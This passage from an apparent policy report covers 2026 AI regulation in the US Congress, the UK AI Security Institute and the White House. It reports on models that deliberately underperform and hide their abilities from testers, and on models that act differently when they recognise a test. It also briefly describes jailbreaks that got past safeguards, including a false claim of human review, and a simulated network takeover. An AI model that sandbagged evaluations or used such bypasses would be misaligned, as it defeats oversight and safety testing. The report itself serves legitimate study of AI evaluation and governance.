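Republican leaders were much less worried. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother American innovation. The House had four working days left before a recess that would last until after the November elections. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said Chinese President Xi Jinping had promised not to stand in AI's way. In the same week, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called agreement on federal rules "almost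 unimaginable this year".

Company leaders called for rules, but the companies disagreed about what those rules should be. OpenAI supported talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. The journalist Shakeel Hashim calls the draft weaker than a bill already before the House and says it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). His article is an opinion piece, but Congress had few experts of its own and was considering a bill written by a company that the bill would regulate. Dickinson expects regulatory capture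 to begin this way.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI besides the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

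| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block or halt them |

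The proposals would build different kinds of expertise. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models themselves, both before a company used them internally and before it released them. This would fill a gap Kwon and Casper found in state laws, which give officials only summaries of the risks from internal models. Under the other two proposals, outside testers would hold much of the practical knowledge. This may be quicker, since a testing organisation can pay more than a government department. But officials who have never tested a model may struggle to tell a careful report from a careless one, as bank regulators struggled to do under Basel II.

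The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three to address the pace of development directly. Under the act, CAISI could make a company set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The US government has mostly used its knowledge of inputs to compete, through chip controls and spending, but under this act officials would use it to slow the country's own developers.

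To do so, they would have to know how much compute a company uses, how efficient its methods have become, and how much of its research is already done by AI. A limit on American companies alone could also let a less careful rival overtake them, as the one-sided safety rule did in the 2013 race model.

The draft's most obvious weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even at the low end of Barnett's estimates, a threefold fall each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold in that time (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2).

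The history of the FRONTIER Act best shows how far opinion moved in 2026. A June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July with uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version is stricter and, like the other two proposals, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not signed on to it, so the bill has lost its Republican sponsor.

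The September warnings probably helped bring about the change, but the Hugging Face break-in, the election and the Nvidia scandal all fell within the same five months. The basic idea of testing frontier models came before any of these events. A bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also dates from July. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

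### Danger, China and what members knew

Supporters of regulation mostly argued that AI was dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal cited rogue agents, and Schiff cited developers losing control of their systems. Obernolte said that the FRONTIER Act would both protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Moran wanted safeguards but also wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Trump cited China, and Johnson cited innovation, as reasons for Congress to hold back.

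China came up in the debate more as a reason to regulate lightly than as a reason to spend. Chips were an exception, as members of both parties supported tighter export controls on them that autumn. A legislator can consistently want to test American models and deny chips to China, but the chip bills have gone further because restricting a foreign rival does little harm to American voters and most American companies.

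Several of the members who wrote these proposals know an unusual amount about AI. Obernolte has a master's degree in it, Lieu studied computer science, and Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. They faced the same events as their colleagues and chose to write rules, which gives some support to the oversight argument. But an interest in AI probably led them both to study the technology and to write the bills. Their proposals also differ. Obernolte wanted national standards to replace state laws, while Beyer's draft keeps stronger state laws in place and puts inspectors inside the companies.

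By contrast, a senior Democrat on a House committee told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damaged a speaker's credibility. The member also said it "would be a waste" to have staff learn much about AI when a special committee could do the work. This is a reasonable division of labour for someone with a handful of aides and a dozen other subjects to cover, but it means that most members will rely on a colleague's judgment when they vote on AI.

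Lieu has proposed such a committee to the Democratic leadership, and in September most of the people Solender spoke to thought it had a decent chance. The Democrats retake Congress in January 2027, but any bill they pass will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

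## The UK AI Security Institute

Congress has been drafting bills on frontier AI with few experts of its own, whereas Britain began hiring experts in 2023 but still has no general law on frontier AI for them to enforce. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is therefore a good example of what a government does with technical knowledge when it has little power over the companies that supply it.

### Hiring the experts

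In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots. Safety was part of the plan, but ministers talked mostly about building "sovereign" British capability and getting public services to use AI. In June they appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI". By Hogarth's account, the technology department then employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. Under him the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce concentrated on risks, and in November, at the Bletchley Park summit, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Money intended largely for national capability ended up paying for safety research, and Hogarth's appointment seems to have been a major reason.

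The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and other senior researchers came from Google DeepMind and Oxford. In 2025 it advertised packages of about £65,000 to £145,000, and roughly half of the top figure was a special allowance for technical skill. These packages were high for the civil service but low for the AI industry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still credits the institute with drawing top technical people into government. Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire at least a hundred good people if it makes exceptions to its own pay rules, although David Krueger's warning that companies outbid governments for talent is fair.

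People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

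In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes a new emphasis on national security and crime. Kyle's department said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse but continued testing models for dangerous abilities much as before.

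### What the tests involve

The institute tests models before and after release, mainly to find out how much they can help with biological and chemical weapons, how well they can hack, and whether they can act without human direction. It also attacks the safeguards developers put around their models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, then using their own algorithm when it refused.

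The attackers' main goal is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer almost any harmful question in a given field. In its first trends report, published in December 2025, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. Safeguards can therefore improve quickly when a developer works on them, but the institute had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

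Two companies have described what they changed as a result. In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent and later in GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers access to prototypes of its safeguards, to versions of the models without the usual refusals, and to the reasoning of the separate model that watches for dangerous requests. This let them see why an attack had failed and adjust it. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI says it responded with engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement, and new training for its filters.

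The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Anthropic's filters, which screen what users ask Claude and what it answers. One attack got past them by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another disguised harmful exchanges so thoroughly that Anthropic redesigned the filter system instead of patching it.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in looking cooperative. But they also admitted to specific flaws. The testing went further than in the facial recognition case, because the testers worked with internal tools that customers never see.

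A test of hacking skill had less effect on the developer. In April 2026 the institute published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On a set of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The institute also had it attempt a complete takeover of a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the testers estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-protected company. The results mainly supported Anthropic's earlier decision to limit the model to selected partners.

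Some of the institute's findings concern rivals' progress. It reports that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

The institute shares much of its method. Several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

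### Access on other people's terms

Testing before release depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. At Bletchley the leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most had not yet given the institute access to a model before release. Access improved later that year. The institute has never had a legal right to access, and it has no power to delay or block a model, however badly the model does in testing.

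In September 2026 the White House showed how fragile the arrangement was by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Washington dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without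 access.

Seventeen days is a short time, but the British could do nothing to end it sooner. The institute mostly gathers knowledge of hazards, which ought to be the easiest kind to share, and Britain is one of America's closest allies, yet the White House treated early access to a model as something to control. Perhaps this was to be expected, since knowledge of hazards is also useful in an arms race.

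Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but ministers kept postponing the legislation. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October 2026 they were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. That month the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

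*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory power over access to models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to stop a model. There are also no controls on how companies train models or use them internally.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, published a letter from the institute's directors. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity to oversee and control them. They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in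 the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he offers the institute's help with evaluating models and asks AI companies to be transparent, but does not propose to compel them.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why not, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The fear has some basis. A British law could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it could not make an American company defy the White House, and the company might choose not to sell there. But the leading companies still sell their models in the European Union, which has an AI law, although some products have arrived there late.

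Britain's experience bears out about half of what the oversight argument predicts. Officials learned a great deal, companies fixed flaws, and the institute's warning reached the prime minister in plain language and changed what he said in public. None of this has yet produced a binding rule. Dependence on voluntary access may even discourage one, because a government that relies on the companies for both its technology and its information has more to lose by upsetting them.

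### METR's desk inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

This kind of access suits some questions better than testing a nearly finished model. The directors warned in their letter that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that improvement without human involvement had come much closer. Evaluators can learn only part of this by questioning a model. They also have to see how engineers work, how much they delegate and how often they check the results, which METR tried to find out by studying Anthropic's internal use of AI. Burnham, supported by the institute's staff, rang the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend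 and asked what they were seeing in their own research.

The institute can also draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge of real attackers, and it can tell a minister in confidence what METR would have to redact. Neither body can stop a release. The comparison with banks also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic chose its examiners and could presumably end their access. Even if METR redacted nothing, the government would have no legal means of acting on what it read.

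### Money for safety and money for growth

If learning about AI makes governments race, we would expect Britain to have spent more on building AI as the institute learned more. At first sight, the recent figures can be read as showing that it did.

| Programme | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Original taskforce | £100 million | April 2023 |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | June 2025 |
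| AI funding through UK Research and Innovation | £1.6 billion over four years | Before the 2026 Budget |
| Extra money for AISI | £120 million | October 2026 |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | October 2026 |
| Extra money for the Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | October 2026 |

AI is the biggest single investment area for 2026 to 2030 at UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, according to a government release reposted by UKPOL. The funder's commitment to AI averages £400 million a year. The institute's budget in 2025 was about £66 million, roughly a sixth of that. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because the institute also has priority access to public supercomputers and some of the research money will presumably go to safety.

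The timing of the government's computing decisions fits the race argument poorly. In August 2024, when the institute had been testing models for months, the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative plans for public AI computing, including the Edinburgh machine. The following January it promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and in June it revived the Edinburgh machine. Nothing the institute found in those ten months accounts for both the cut and the reversal. A tight budget explains the cut, and the government's desperation for economic growth explains the reversal much better than any evaluation does.

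The October 2026 package favoured protection, with about two thirds of its listed funding (£415 million of £621 million) going to security, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). But HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also presents security spending as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain. In the same document, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, discusses cyber attacks and biological risks, then argues that Britain needs its own chips and AI companies because "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Narayan treats these hazards as a reason to build, which broadly fits the race argument, but does not cite any of the institute's results.

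In the clearest public use of the institute's findings so far, Burnham argued for restraint. Others could argue against restraint by citing its finding that the gap between open Chinese models and closed American ones is narrowing, as the US House committees that want American alternatives did with a similar finding.

Britain is a favourable test of the idea that knowledge makes governments cautious, because it has less reason to race. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and no British government could plausibly reach the frontier first by spending £60 million at a time. If the same institute reported to an American president, in the country with the world's leading developers, its evaluations might be used to help that country compete.

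The package also ties the government more closely to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million it is due to receive in public money.

### How much a tester has to understand

The sociologist Harry Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a specialist field competently without being able to practise it. He acquired this expertise in gravitational-wave physics. In a test published in 2006, most of the physicists who compared his written answers with a specialist's could not tell them apart, but he could not have built a detector. Critics say AI regulators are similarly able to discuss model training but not to do it.

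*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* develops this by comparing six ways of overseeing AI, ordered by how far the system's abilities exceed its overseers'. The easiest case is COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts hardly better than untrained volunteers, and it is opaque only because its maker keeps the method secret, so a court could solve the problem by ordering disclosure. AISI is the fifth case, where disclosing the weights and training logs would not stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test.

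The paper acknowledges a rival explanation, that the bodies overseeing the strongest systems also have the weakest powers. The US Food and Drug Administration does well in the comparison. It mostly deals with narrow medical AI that its reviewers can assess, but it can also order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. The institute has neither advantage, so six cases cannot show which one matters more. I suspect that, for now, the missing powers matter more. When the institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried, they understood enough to know that the safeguards had failed, but they could not require better ones.

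Many of the institute's researchers have also built AI systems, so they don't fit Collins's category neatly. But their experience will become outdated, and the institute can't renew it by training a frontier model. Its entire 2025 budget would not have covered the computing for one training run at California's threshold, which costs roughly $140 million.

The reply to the critics is that a test can be useful without explaining the model. Engineers would learn from a crash test whether passengers survive even if nobody could calculate how the metal folds. A working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, and the three complete takeovers of the simulated network prove that the model is capable of one, however it works internally.

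Testing gives stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the model had failed all ten times, the true rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent, since a model that succeeds that often has about a one in twenty chance of ten straight failures (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). More attempts would narrow the range only if the model was trying to succeed.

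In an experiment published in December 2025, the institute studied whether testers could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities when tested, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Questioning the models failed because the deceptive ones imitated weaker models well. The most dependable way to recover the hidden ability was to train the model a little further on correct examples of the task, sometimes just one, although this also improved some of the honest models and so risked false accusations. A tester can do this without understanding how the model works, but only if the developer lets it retrain the model. Most outside evaluators don't get that access, and British law doesn't let evaluators demand it.

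## Washington's response to Claude Mythos in 2026

The US government has far more power over the leading AI companies than Britain does, but in early 2026 it was much less interested in regulating them. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Within ten weeks, the Trump administration had signed new testing agreements, issued an executive order on advanced models and forced Anthropic to switch off two later models.

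### American policy before April 2026

After revoking Biden's AI order in January 2025, President Trump mostly removed rules or blocked new ones. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists a July 2025 plan to remove burdensome regulations and a December 2025 order against differing state AI laws. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state rules on AI development and to stop states from punishing developers for what other people do with their models, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026).

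The government still tested models. Under Biden, CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results. Howard Lutnick renamed the unit in June 2025 but kept it. After the March proposals, the law firm Jenner & Block's briefing *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* advised leading developers to expect more contact with the government, possibly including requests for information about what their models could do. Testing would therefore probably have increased somewhat anyway.

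The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court, even though officials who wanted to understand Mythos had to rely on the company. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

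### From a bank briefing to new testing agreements

Anthropic's internal tests showed that Mythos Preview could find more hidden software flaws, and find them faster, than any existing tool or human team. The company gave access only to a small group of vetted organisations, which could use the model to fix their own systems. On 7 April the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, privately briefed the heads of five major banks, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He said Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the bankers knew about the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

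Ten days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei. By then the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reports that any deal would probably go through civilian agencies and leave out the Pentagon because of the court fight. The request for access is consistent with both predictions, since the government could use Mythos to protect American banks or to attack a rival's systems.

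The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, met with technology companies and trade groups in late April. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what a model could do even if the public version would refuse. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the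 agreements allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI expected the work to improve products and to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", so the same tests would inform it about both the hazards of AI models and the country's rivals.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation and beating China first. Some sources at the leading companies said their companies were cooperating to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

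The administration planned to go further on 21 May with an order giving the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement, according to CyberScoop. The Brennan Center reported that he was concerned it would stifle innovation. The investor David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade him to wait, then dropped his opposition when officials cut the period to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Nothing suggests that officials had by then learned that 30 days was enough to test a model properly.

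### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, eight weeks after the bank briefing. It sets up four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who is responsible | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmarking | The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Agencies measure a model's hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model" |
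| Early government access | The same agencies, with developers | Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners |
| Trusted partners | Government and developers together | They choose organisations to receive the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | The Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and industry | It coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute fixes |

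Agencies had 30 days to form the clearinghouse and 60 days for the rest. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, which may be well before it releases the model to the public. If a company plans to give a new model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no further waiting period, so the company could release the model to the public a day or six months after 1 October.

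The "covered frontier model" label depends on what a model can do, so a developer cannot escape it by training more efficiently. This avoids a major fault of the compute thresholds in state law. But the tests cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The threshold is also classified, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company can look up California's compute threshold before it buys any chips, but it has to ask officials about the federal one, and outsiders cannot check whether two companies with similar models get the same answer.

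The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Involving it makes practical sense because it has some of the government's best hacking expertise. But it also has an obvious use for a model that finds unknown flaws, and the order gives it the main say over which models the government examines early.

The Congressional Research Service noted that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to identify the risks, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Service also thought participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. Such questions are the closest the order comes to teaching officials about training.

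Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. CAISI had already been doing such testing, so the bigger change was in who leads it. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only consulted.

### The national security memorandum of 5 June

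Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. Its stated aim was "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Intelligence agencies were to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology. The memorandum also called for secure computing facilities and help in protecting American models from theft and distillation.

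The memorandum also orders a training curriculum so that national security staff "maintain literacy on the current AI frontier", including what AI cannot do. The training is largely meant to help the government adopt AI faster, which is close to what the race argument predicts. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The memorandum does call for research into making AI reliable and controllable, and it says that commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls the passages on rights lip service.

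But Mythos probably did not cause the memorandum, which never mentions the model. Under one clause, no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Another directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Both look like responses to the February dispute with Anthropic, which took place before officials had any reason to worry about Mythos. Like the order, the memorandum came with no new money.

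### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order issued ten days earlier had created no power to block a model, but the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to do much the same thing.

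The warning came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

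Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, Anthropic took one of the best available tools from defenders when it switched off Fable 5, without depriving foreign attackers of anything useful.

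Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told Sy in an interview that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after it improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government gave no details of its concern in the directive.

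The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

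Anthropic promised to give designated government agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for their tests. The company had worked with the government for two years and might have offered much of this anyway. But the arrangement is hard to call voluntary, because the administration had just shown that it could shut down a company's best product within hours.

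The episode also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on the first point. If officials had used such a scale in June, they would have needed to test other models before acting, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that doing so would have changed the decision.

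Anthropic wanted Congress to create a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. Others objected to the controls themselves. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter saying the suspension endangered America's lead in AI, and Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* argued that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

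The government put pressure on OpenAI as well as Anthropic, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) concluded that the order had in effect set up an involuntary approval system. The legal text contradicts this, but within a month of the order the government had restricted new models from two leading American developers.

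### The instruction that CAISI stop publishing

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while agencies carried out the new order. The article, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's "White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time" and the Office of Senator Budd's "CAISI Letter" (2026) are based on that article and do not independently confirm it. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that many agencies contributed to Trump's AI agenda.

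Ramkumar's sources linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But agencies were also competing. The Journal described the order as a win for Bessent and for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and one of the officials behind the instruction. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Officials taking over a rival agency's work might want that agency to stop publishing even if its reports were harmless.

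Secrecy is sometimes justified. A detailed account of which systems a model can break into would help attackers, and even a vaguer one could draw their attention to useful ideas, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But an overall score reveals much less, and Britain's AISI had already published its results on Mythos Preview in April.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that public findings help other researchers and strengthen the American AI industry, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Budd favoured openness because he wanted the United States to stay ahead, though the same concern can also lead politicians towards secrecy.

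NIST has since published the joint CAISI and AISI assessment of Kimi K3, which the two bodies tested in July, so the pause either had exceptions or did not last. If CAISI reports mainly on Chinese models, the public will learn about the hazards of those models from the government and about the hazards of American models from the companies that sell them. This already happened with Fable 5, when the public learned of CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards from Anthropic, which could choose whether to mention it.

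### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the early-access framework on time. It showed the text to selected companies the next day but did not publish it. The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many people outside government had expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

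Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At the August meeting, companies could not scan or photograph the final version and had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' September report *Scoop* (2026). Semafor reported industry concern that companies that had not been briefed might not volunteer their models for review. The arrangement also gave the largest developers a say in rules that smaller competitors could not read, which is close to the regulatory capture Dickinson describes.

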